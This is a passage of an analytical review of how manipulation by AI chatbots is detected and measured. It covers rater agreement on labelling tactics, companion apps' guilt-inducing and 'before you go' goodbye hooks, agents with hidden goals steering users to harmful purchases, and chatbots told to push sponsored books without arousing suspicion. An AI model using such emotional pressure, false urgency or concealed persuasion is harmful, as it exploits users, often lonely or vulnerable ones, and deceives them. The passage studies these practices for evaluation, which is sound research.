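So far we have treated the user's rating as the standard, but whether we should depends on the question. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* that evaluations of interactive systems should reflect the first-person perspective of the user who takes the actions. They also separate quality from preference, since a reader can dislike a certain kind of story and still think it is a good one. Similarly, Ruth could find the assistant pushy and still think its advice was excellent.

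*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire on how reliable users find a chatbot's output, makes a stronger argument that agreement between raters isn't a meaningful test of the questionnaire, because an observer of someone else's session can report only the observer's own impression. I think this is right for a question like "Did you feel pressured?" If Ruth says she did, five readers who disagree don't override her answer. The argument doesn't apply to "Did the assistant invent the deadline?", because Ruth and the readers are all estimating the same fact and any of them can be wrong.

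A participant's own report may be unstable, even if nobody else can overrule it. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 real conversations between eleven people and various chatbots on assigned topics such as friends, money and politics. The participants recorded their feelings, what the chatbot had done in each turn and what they would have preferred. In a pilot, three annotators tried to predict these answers for seven of the conversations, one of which turned out to be an annotator's own. Weeks later, this person matched 80.5% of their own yes/no answers, not far above their 73.4% for other people's conversations. They also gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had suited them. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that a stranger can't be expected to predict a participant's answers perfectly.

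The three annotators, all strangers to the participants, correctly predicted 74% to 81% of the yes/no answers about how participants wanted the chatbot to behave. They did much worse at identifying what participants had come for, such as venting, advice or feeling less alone. Their lists overlapped with the participants' own by only 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 means identical lists, though the annotators may have ticked too few boxes. If readers can't tell whether someone came for company or for information, they will struggle to judge whether a chatbot exploited that person's loneliness.

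Lubrano and colleagues also gave the prediction task to eleven language models. Every model was better at predicting what participants said the chatbot had done than what they had wanted it to do, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The models also tracked feelings less well for participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.20) than for the others (0.31). This result is tentative because only five participants reported a diagnosis, but people with a diagnosis may be among those an evaluator most wants to protect.

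Reading someone's emotions from text is hard even when they wrote it for an audience. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or mark it neutral. Six readers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The readers' agreement with the writer ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

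| Who labelled the posts | Share of the author's emotions found | Share of labels that matched the author's |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who resembled the author | 29% | 38% |
| Readers who differed from the author | 24% | 36% |
| Language models | 50% | 38% |

The figures are averages across emotions. Readers who resembled the author did significantly better than those who didn't, though the difference is small. The language models found many more of the author's emotions than the readers did, and their labels were correct at least as often. Some of this advantage may again come from consistency, because the models generally agreed with each other more than the people did. Li and colleagues combined labels by majority vote, which discards emotions that only one rater noticed, and this happens more often when raters disagree. But on grief, sadness and curiosity, readers who resembled the author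 did about as well as the models or better.

### Labelling the manipulation itself

Several studies have found that transcript readers agree only modestly on whether a text contains a manipulative tactic. Transcript reading is better suited to this judgment than to working out what users felt, which readers may not be able to do.

Smith and colleagues' interface labelled a chatbot's tactics during the conversation. They first tried to get the labels from the text alone, and two of them independently annotated 100 replies. Agreement between the two ranged from a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486, although they had designed the study and presumably knew its 17 tactics better than a hired reader would. An LLM classifier's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappas from 0.010 to 0.106). The researchers stopped trying to classify replies and instead had the manipulative model choose a tactic before writing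 each reply. They used that choice as the label in their trial of live warnings.

An outside evaluator can't do this, because it requires control over the model. It also doesn't prove that the labels were right. None of the twelve interviewees rejected a label outright, but accepting a label already on the screen is much easier than choosing it from a list of 17.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, a different team (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents trying to influence each other. They paid 247 people to check the labels of their LLM judge, and two people rated each of 53 transcripts. In the first part, raters answered yes/no questions, such as whether an agent had made a threat or had argued for its proposal rather than just presenting it neutrally. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.27. Raters answered yes about a third of the time, so when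 one rater said yes, the other also said yes only about half the time.

In the second part, raters saw passages that the LLM judge had flagged and said whether each flag was correct. Raw agreement was higher, at 76%, but kappa was only 0.14. For flagged false claims, raters agreed 77% of the time with a kappa of 0.01. They accepted most of the flags, and two people who each accept 87% of flags at random will agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, of them. Reporting only percentage agreement can therefore make a label look reliable when raters agree on it barely more often than chance.

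Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used conversations between people from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, where contestants have good reasons to manipulate each other. They thought these conversations were more realistic than the film dialogue in MentalManip, an earlier dataset of manipulative conversations. Five students attended training sessions with worked examples, then labelled 220 dialogues using a reference manual. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.429.

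| What people labelled | Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics in 100 chatbot replies (Smith and colleagues) | Two of the researchers | 0.352 to 0.486 |
| The same replies | Researchers and an LLM classifier | 0.010 to 0.106 |
| Yes/no questions on AI-to-AI transcripts (Smith, Guo and colleagues) | Two paid raters | 0.27 |
| The same kind of questions | Paid raters and an LLM judge | 0.45 |
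| Whether the LLM judge's flags were correct | Two paid raters | 0.14 |
| Manipulation in 220 *Survivor* dialogues (Khanna and colleagues) | Five trained students | 0.429 |

Only the 100 replies came from a chatbot talking to a person about their own concerns. The experts and lay raters in the study by Akbulut and colleagues agreed less than any pair in the table, but they were rating deliberately difficult responses.

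### What a low kappa says about accuracy

It is tempting to conclude from these numbers that transcript readers are useless, but readers can disagree often and still be fairly accurate. Suppose that half the conversations are manipulative, and that two readers each classify a share a of them correctly, whether manipulative or not, and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Chance agreement is one half, and so

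κ = (2a − 1)²

A kappa of 0.27 then corresponds to readers who are right 76% of the time, and a kappa of 0.43 to readers who are right 83% of the time. Readers with 70% accuracy, like those in the first section's invented example, would have a kappa of 0.16. If three readers with 76% accuracy voted, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

Taking a majority vote among transcript readers depends on their errors being independent. If most readers miss the same false deadline, voting won't correct the error, and only an answer key can reveal it.

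People often agree with an LLM judge more than with each other. The same reasoning explains this, because a steady judge adds less noise to the comparison than a second person does. Smith, Guo and colleagues found a kappa of 0.45 between people and the judge, and 0.27 between people. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and their kappa was 0.337 with LLM judges and 0.189 with each other. Under the simple model above, a reader who is right 76% of the time would have a kappa of 0.52 with a perfect judge and 0.27 with another reader like themselves.

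Taken literally, the model implies that the LLM judge in *Inter-Agent Influence* was about 93% accurate. That figure is surely too high, because the judge and the raters used the same definitions and could make the same mistakes. When two raters gave the same answer to a first-part question, the judge agreed with them 84% of the time. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the judge tends to agree with readers when they agree with each other, and those readers may all have missed what the participant experienced.

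LLM judges don't always do this well either. Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that agreed with them far less than they agreed with each other. It had to label individual replies, whereas the judge in *Inter-Agent Influence* answered broader questions about whole transcripts. Evaluators can't assume that a judge will work on a new labelling task because it worked on an earlier one.

### What raises and lowers agreement

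Readers agree more about obvious tactics than subtle ones. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the kappa between raters was 0.39 for whether an agent had made a threat and 0.17 for whether it had gone beyond neutral presentation. The students who labelled *Survivor* dialogues found anger and shaming straightforward, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Feigned innocence is hard to label because an innocent person would use the same words. Researchers who coded the goodbye messages of companion apps agreed almost perfectly, but they knew where to look, since each message was a reply to someone who had just said they were leaving.

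Readers of Ruth's conversation would therefore probably agree about "Before you go" and disagree about the remark that fluent speakers rarely fail exams. But participants are also most likely to notice the obvious tactics. When the interviewees talked to the first version of the manipulative agent built by Smith and colleagues, they often recognised what it was doing without labels, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. Readers are likely to agree least about the subtle tactics, where evaluators need them most because participants are less likely to notice those tactics themselves.

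Agreement also falls when raters choose among many similar categories. When the assistant says it would hate to see its work on Ruth's schedule go to waste, one reader may call it a guilt appeal and another an appeal for sympathy. Their answers match only if the evaluator counts both tactics as emotional pressure. Smith and colleagues grouped their 17 tactics into three broad types of pressure, which the interviewees found easier to follow. In *AttuneBench*, language models scored at most 0.14 for naming the participant's exact emotion, and from 0.23 to 0.28 with partial credit for a similar one, such as "nervous" in place of "jittery".

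Broad categories lose information, however. An evaluator who records only "emotional pressure" can't later find out whether a change to the assistant made it appeal to fear instead of guilt. It is safer to collect detailed labels, merge them into broad categories afterwards and report agreement for both.

Vague instructions cause disagreements that look like differences in perception. Smith, Guo and colleagues read 48 cases in which raters had rejected the LLM judge's label. The judge was plainly wrong in twelve, and almost all the rest came from ambiguous instructions. One question asked whether an agent had at any point offered to change its proposal. The judge counted offers made at any time, while the raters independently ignored those made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. The judge also tended to follow the worked examples, which were somewhat broader than the definitions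 the raters followed.

Ruth's midnight deadline would cause the same kind of problem in a transcript evaluation. Some readers will flag any deadline they can't verify, and others will give the assistant the benefit of the doubt. Giving readers a written rule, or better still the price list, would settle most of these cases.

Training presumably helps as well, though these studies don't show how much. The trained students had a higher kappa than the paid raters, who received only written guidance and a short tour of the interface, but the two groups labelled different material and answered different questions. Training can also raise agreement by teaching everyone the same arbitrary convention. For example, readers taught to label every unverified deadline as manipulative will agree with each other, but they will also flag many honest shop notices.

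None of these studies tested whether readers agree more when they know the AI's goal. I expect they would, partly because knowing the goal helps them interpret what the AI says. Once readers know that the company wants its assistant to sell annual plans, fewer of them will mistake a line about wasted work for a joke. But knowing the goal also gives every reader the same reason for suspicion. In the grooming experiment by Winters and Jeglic, telling students about the conviction raised the share who listed an inappropriate behavior from 59% to 81%. Two students answering independently at those rates would agree 52% of the time without the information and 69% of the time with it, even if neither had become better at recognising grooming.

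Kappa corrects for that increase, but not for readers all flagging the same innocent sentence because the goal makes it look manipulative. An evaluator could check for this by giving some readers a neutral conversation and a false goal. If those readers agree on which lines are manipulative, their agreement comes from what they were told about the goal.

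## Goodbye messages in companion apps, coded by researchers, received live and read as text

To learn what a tactic does to the person who receives it, researchers have to use it on people and record what they do next, because agreement among readers can't show this. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp did this in 2025 with chatbots' replies to users saying goodbye in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. The team coded replies from popular apps, sent similar replies to people who had just been chatting, and showed the same replies to other people as text.

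Companies whose apps earn money from engagement have an obvious reason to care when a user says goodbye. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, which a company may be tempted to exploit. Only about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye explicitly, depending on the data set, though on some apps more than half did after longer conversations.

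### Coding 1,200 replies

The researchers had a simulated user exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." They kept the chatbot's next reply and started again with a new account or a fresh conversation. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

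| Tactic | Example or description | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Demand for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Hook | An offer to show the user a selfie | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on regardless | 12 |

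All six tactics can keep a user talking, but only one, which the researchers call "fear of missing out", does it by withholding something interesting. Most of the others rely on emotional pressure.

The coders found at least one tactic in 374 replies, or 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced none, so a chatbot can offer company without using these tactics.

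The two coders agreed far more than the raters in the previous section, with an alpha of 0.91 to 1.0 depending on the app. Their job was easier because they had built the scheme from these same replies and judged only one message at a time. They analysed only the replies they agreed on, but this can't have changed the results much. At an alpha of 0.91 and a manipulation rate of 13.5%, as on Chai, two coders would disagree on about four replies in 200.

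The choice of categories matters more. Premature-exit messages, such as "You're leaving already?", make up about a third of the manipulative replies, but a friend might say the same thing. Without that category, the overall rate would fall from 37% to around 25%. High agreement shows that both coders could recognise a premature-exit message, but it doesn't show that the message would bother anyone.

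Coders also lack some of the context a real user would have. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Someone who had chosen a possessive character for a role-play might see the grabbed arm as part of the story. Every conversation was also new, so the replies show how the apps respond to new users, not to someone who has chatted with them for a year.

### Receiving the message live

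In the first live experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and asked them to choose one of three farewells. Jessie answered with one of six messages, assigned at random. The control message wished them a calm and peaceful day. Each of the other five used a different tactic, in about a sentence of wording from the coded replies, and together they covered every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so it gave nobody a reason to stay.

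| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

Every tactic increased all three measures, and the hook increased them most. The hook was worded mildly: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Ruth's assistant used almost the same line when it mentioned her surprising answer.

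The Gazette reports that engagement after the goodbye rose by up to 14-fold. Most people in the control group sent nothing, so even a small increase looks large as a multiple. In absolute terms, the hook added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds. Dividing words by messages gives about five words per message after the hook and about ten after each of the other tactics. People answering the hook mostly seem to have prompted Jessie to continue, while those answering the other tactics explained themselves, apologized or objected.

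These participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they had decided to leave. Someone who needs to sleep or catch a train might be harder to keep in the conversation. Jessie could also keep pleading after the assigned message, and did so in at least one conversation. The difference between tactics therefore reflects both the assigned messages and whatever they led to.

### What participants felt and what they wrote back

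After leaving the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the extra engagement came from each feeling. The estimate for one feeling is

indirect effect = a × b

where a is how much the message raised the feeling, and b is how much more people engaged for each additional point of it. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits a pattern of brief, irritated replies. Curiosity helped explain all three measures for the hook. Neglect appears to have shortened conversations by making people less curious. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

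A second experiment, with 1,160 people in a nationally representative American sample, used only the hook and the control message. Half the participants chatted for 5 minutes beforehand and half for 15. People again stayed longer after the hook, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. After the 5-minute chat, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 with the hook and 50 with the control message, while enjoyment was 58 with the hook and 56 with the control. The 15-minute results were similar. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more. This is a good reason to doubt that the hook simply gave them something they wanted.

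Curiosity may still be only a small part of the explanation. In the 15-minute group, the hook raised curiosity ratings by about 15 points, and this increase accounted for an estimated 6 extra seconds. The same hook had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. If its total effect was similar the second time, the curiosity ratings account for less than a tenth of it. Some people may have stayed because it seems rude to leave when someone has one more thing to say. Ratings made after the conversation may also be too imprecise to capture a brief urge to hear the rest.

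The researchers also selected 50 conversations for each tactic in the first experiment, all of which the participant had continued with at least one more message. Two authors coded the participants' replies, and one reply could fall into several categories.

| Jessie's message | Curious | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Neglect | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |
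| Demand for an answer | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Premature exit | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
| Hook | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |

After the hook, everyone in the sample showed curiosity, often by asking what the "one more thing" was. After the restraint message, about a third pushed back, and one participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Some people who received the needy message reassured Jessie while insisting on leaving. Across all five tactics, about three quarters of those who continued said again that they wanted to go.

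That last figure gives transcript readers something to look for. If a user says goodbye twice and the chatbot is still asking questions, a reader can see that the user is struggling to leave without having to guess the user's feelings. The hook's effect is harder to see in a transcript. The coders counted the reply "Sure what is it?" as curiosity, but the participant may have been curious, polite or both.

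The sample also leaves out anyone who closed the chat without answering. Some of them may have been the most annoyed, and others may have thought nothing of the message, so the coded replies don't show what share of all participants resented each tactic.

### Reading the same messages as text

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange instead of chatting. The researchers asked them to imagine using an app made by a fictional company, Companiona. They saw a user say, "I'm going to head off now," followed by a control message or one of the same five manipulative messages. They rated how manipulative the reply was, whether it would make them stop using the app or complain about it to others, and how much blame the company deserved. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

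| Message they read | Wish to quit | Wish to complain | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |
| Neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |

Readers rated every tactic significantly more manipulative than the control, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But the hook didn't significantly increase their wish to quit, complain or sue. For quitting, the figures rule out an increase of more than about 4 points, whereas restraint added 28. The result was less conclusive on a separate question about the company's legal liability, where the hook scored 63.8 and the control 58.0. That difference could be chance or a real increase of up to about 13 points.

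Ranked by how much readers wanted to quit, the five tactics are restraint, neglect, demand for an answer, premature exit and the hook. Ranking them by the share of negative replies in the live chats gives the same order. Two unrelated rankings of five items would match perfectly one time in 120. So people who only imagined being the user seem to have judged quite well which messages would annoy someone in the conversation.

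Readers' reactions were a poor guide to which messages would keep someone in the conversation. The hook ranked lowest for making readers want to quit, but highest on every measure of engagement. The needy message ranked second for making readers want to quit and last for engagement. An evaluator who fixed only the messages readers found most objectionable would leave the most effective one in place.

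In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by such hooks. The reading experiment doesn't quite show this, because readers found the hook more manipulative than the control but didn't much mind it. Perhaps they thought it was a harmless trick, or it sounded friendly to them.

The hook may have looked better to readers because the control message was brusque. The control in the first live experiment was a warm goodbye, but the readers saw "Okay. That's all for now." That message could itself make people want to leave an app, and the control group's average wish to quit was already close to the middle of the scale. The researchers' mediation analysis gives this explanation some support. Readers who saw the hook as more manipulative were more inclined to quit, so something else about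 the hook must have offset that effect, plausibly its friendlier tone.

The exchange also ended before the chatbot gave the message it had hinted at. A useful message would make the hook look more like an ordinary afterthought, but most readers would probably judge it more harshly if the chatbot had made up something trivial to keep the user talking. A reader with the complete transcript can check which it was.

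### Whether people in the conversation noticed

The 2025 experiments don't allow a direct comparison of how participants and readers judged manipulation. The live participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment, but the researchers did not ask them whether they felt manipulated. The readers did rate manipulation, but they had not talked with Jessie themselves, and each read a short scripted exchange rather than a particular participant's chat. We therefore can't tell whether someone who typed "Sure what is it?" had recognised the hook and answered anyway.

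After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". One compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. These comments suggest that at least some people noticed the emotional pressure without being asked about it. But people seldom post screenshots of messages that seem unremarkable to them, so the thread can't show how many failed to notice it.

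A newer abstract of the research, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that curiosity does less to keep people engaged when they perceive manipulative intent, and calls this a cognitive defense. The finding fits the research on persuasion knowledge, in which people resist influence more readily once a motive comes to mind. The same abstract accompanied an August event in the HBS AI Institute's series *The Prompt* (2026).

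How much this finding means for evaluators depends on how the researchers established it, which the abstract doesn't describe. If they randomly made the motive obvious to some participants, noticing it probably made the message less effective at keeping people in the conversation. If they only asked people afterwards how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, people's reactions to the message could instead have shaped their answers. Those who weren't curious to begin with may have found it easier to see the message as a ploy, and those who stayed may have preferred to think they had a good reason.

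A researcher testing how well a hook works on unsuspecting users should first measure how long they stay and then ask what they noticed, because questions during a chat can make participants suspicious.

### Guilt after months instead of minutes

The weak results for neediness may not apply to people who have used a companion for a long time. The researchers expected guilt to play little part in their experiments, because people mostly feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and participants wouldn't become very close to Jessie in 15 minutes. The second experiment doesn't show whether neediness affects long-term users more, because it tested only the hook and compared 5 minutes with 15, both far too short for an attachment to form.

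De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a needy goodbye appeals to two impulses. An attached user turns to the companion for comfort, so leaving means giving that up. People also want to look after someone who seems distressed, so leaving a chatbot that says it is lonely feels like abandoning it. De Freitas predicts that such appeals would keep users longer if researchers strengthened their attachment, for example through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure. If so, a one-off experiment might underestimate the guilt that attached users feel. In earlier research that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

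In interviews, long-term users describe much stronger pressure than Jessie applied. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could examine the companion's words as well as the user's account of the relationship. Some companions asked users for care and repeatedly coaxed them to keep talking. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

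This is good evidence that such messages occur and matter to some users, but it can't show how common they are. Chen and Hiniker recruited mostly through online communities and approached people who had posted about their experiences. These participants may have had unusually intense relationships with their companions. They also chose which excerpts to share, so someone who never thought of the coaxing as a problem might have left it out. Chen and Hiniker cite earlier research showing that users of social platforms often regard the emotional effort a platform encourages as ordinary relationship maintenance and don't see the design choice behind it.

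Larger groups of users also report discomfort when a companion seems to need them. *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026) draws on 1,131 online posts and a survey of 610 people. According to a Brazilian news report on the research, Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*, users felt more vulnerable when companions expressed sadness at their absence or made them feel obliged to stay. Many worried that the companion depended on them. Yet users who saw their companion as emotionally capable also tended to report better well-being. A satisfaction rating could miss the sense of obligation, because the same relationship may both comfort and burden a person.

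Some users recognise both the pressure and the business motive. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes a user's complaint about an account-deletion message that mentioned "the love that we shared". The user objected to the word "we" and accused the company of trying to upset children so they would reconsider at the last moment.

Recognising what a message is doing doesn't always make it easy to resist. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes Martin, a married man in his fifties whose companion begged him to "keep me anyway" when he tried to leave. Martin knew software had generated the plea, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. He ended the relationship, and afterwards he shook, cried and slept badly. An evaluator who asked him only whether he realised a machine had written the messages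 would not have learned how hard it was for him to leave.

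## What people notice while an AI steers their choices, and the case of false deadlines

Nobody asked the people who chatted with Jessie whether they felt manipulated, but participants in the trial by Sabour and colleagues could say so in their own words. The trial compared a neutral agent with two manipulative ones. Each of the 233 participants worked through three dilemmas. Half the participants faced purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the other half faced emotional problems, such as coping with a critical boss. Each purchase dilemma offered one good option, an apparent scam, a product that cost more than the budget, and one that was cheap at first but needed a subscription. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, chatted with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

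The first manipulative agent had only a hidden goal. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 points for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. The second agent had the same goal plus a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and urgency. All three agents, even the neutral one, had instructions to make participants feel that they had reached the conclusion on their own. A participant's report of having decided freely may therefore show only that the agent followed its instructions.

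| Choice and agent | Harmful shifts | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0 of 40 |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 5 of 38 (13.2%) |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 11 of 38 (28.9%) |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 1 of 39 (2.6%) |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 86.5% | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
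| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

In a harmful shift, the participant's favorite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The rates come from the results tables in the paper's second version, dated February 2025. Its abstract gives different figures for financial choices, 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral agent. The tables are more believable because their figures add up to 100% with the other possible outcomes, while the abstract's don't.

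Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still found it helpful. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation and saw these agents as equally beneficial. This slightly overstates the result, because in the financial dilemmas significantly fewer people found the agent with tactics helpful than found the neutral agent helpful. Someone can also notice that an assistant is pushing a product and still find its comparison of battery lives useful. Still, with ratings this high, a satisfaction survey would have missed most of the problem.

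### Remarks that nobody asked for

The last column of the table comes from an open question about participants' overall impressions. The researchers read the answers and counted those that mentioned signs of manipulation, such as a feeling that the agent had an ulterior motive. Nobody had raised the subject, so these participants must have thought of it themselves.

Such remarks almost certainly understate how many people noticed the push. To be counted, a participant had to notice it, remember it, think it worth writing down and describe it clearly enough for the researchers to recognise it. Someone who expects every shopping assistant to push certain products might write about its tone or speed instead. The interviewee quoted earlier, who felt pushed but "didn't know how", might have left the box empty. Each participant also gave one overall impression of three conversations, so they could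 easily have forgotten an uneasy moment in the first by the end of the third.

However, the remarks were rarely mistaken. Across both kinds of dilemma, 23 of the 154 people who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with one of the 79 who talked to the neutral agent. If we treat a remark as a flag, the hit rate is 15% and the false-alarm rate is 1.3%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 and a very strict threshold (c) of about 1.6. The sensitivity is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on that single false alarm. An evaluator who gets an unprompted complaint of this kind should take it seriously, but the absence of complaints is very weak evidence that an agent isn't manipulative.

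People mentioned ulterior motives more often after financial dilemmas (21%) than after emotional ones (9%), but the sample was small, so the gap is only suggestive. Sabour and colleagues take it as a sign that the influence was more covert in emotional matters. Research on persuasion knowledge suggests another explanation. It is easy to imagine why a shopping assistant might favor one fitness tracker, but much harder to see what an AI would gain from getting you to vent your anger at a friend. Participants may have noticed equally odd advice in both kinds of dilemma but thought of a motive only in the financial ones.

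The list of tactics may also have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% of participants remarked on the agent with tactics and 13.2% on the one without, although this difference could be due to chance. Harmful shifts were about equally common with both agents. If the difference in remarks is real, an evaluator who relied on them would judge the agent with tactics to be much worse, even though the two did about the same damage.

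### Asking shoppers directly

Researchers could instead ask everyone whether the AI was steering them, but the question suggests there was something to notice. Some people will say yes because they search their memory for anything odd or assume that researchers wouldn't ask without a reason.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked this question after a realistic shopping task. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Both the search page and the chatbot put sponsored books first. In one version the chatbot did nothing more, in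 another the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and in a third they told it to do so without arousing suspicion.

Before revealing any of this, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system had seemed to favor.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they picked out that were sponsored |
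|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot, open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

About 11% of people reported bias even when the system only put sponsored books first. Most were probably guessing, since the books they picked out were not much more likely to be sponsored than the 20% expected by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 11% and a hit rate of 22%, d′ for open persuasion is about 0.5 and c is about 1.0. People reported steering more readily than in the open answers collected by Sabour and colleagues, but they were worse at distinguishing persuasion from its absence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute all of this to the question, but an evaluator who reported only the 22% would still be counting many guesses as detections.

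The follow-up question helps because it has a right answer. Suppose a share p of the people who reported bias really knew which books the chatbot was pushing, and the rest guessed, with a chance g of picking a sponsored one. The share of correct picks is then

p + (1 − p)g

If g is 37.6%, the figure for the chatbot that only placed books first, then p is about 68% for open persuasion and 49% for concealed persuasion. Multiplying each p by the share of shoppers who reported bias implies that roughly 15% of all shoppers detected the open persuasion and 7% detected the concealed persuasion. Sabour and colleagues could have checked awareness in a similar way by asking participants which of the four options the agent had wanted them to choose.

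Asking people directly whether an AI was biased can also miss some who know what it is doing. In another version of the experiment, the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Only 39.9% of these shoppers reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled advertisement isn't bias. Ruth might likewise answer no to "Was the assistant biased?" but yes to "Was it trying to sell you the annual plan?"

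Salvi and colleagues conclude that concealment makes the persuasion nearly invisible. Detection was low in absolute terms, but concealed persuasion also swayed fewer people than open persuasion. Compared with the chatbot that only placed books first, open persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and concealed persuasion raised it by 13.8. The researchers' combined detection score, which is zero for anyone who noticed nothing, rose by 14.3 points with open persuasion and 5.9 with concealed persuasion. Compared with open persuasion, concealment therefore reduced both influence and detection by about 60%, so the chatbot seems to have been harder to notice largely because it pushed less.

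In both versions, people's satisfaction with their choice was a poor indicator of whether the chatbot had influenced it. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those exposed to open persuasion kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 points, from roughly 38%. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. That may well be right, but the sponsored books were selected at random, so the chatbot had no good reason to recommend them over the others. After open persuasion, 61% of participants chose a sponsored book, but about 27% would presumably have chosen one anyway. Individual shoppers can't tell whether they would have, because they don't know what they would have picked without the sales talk.

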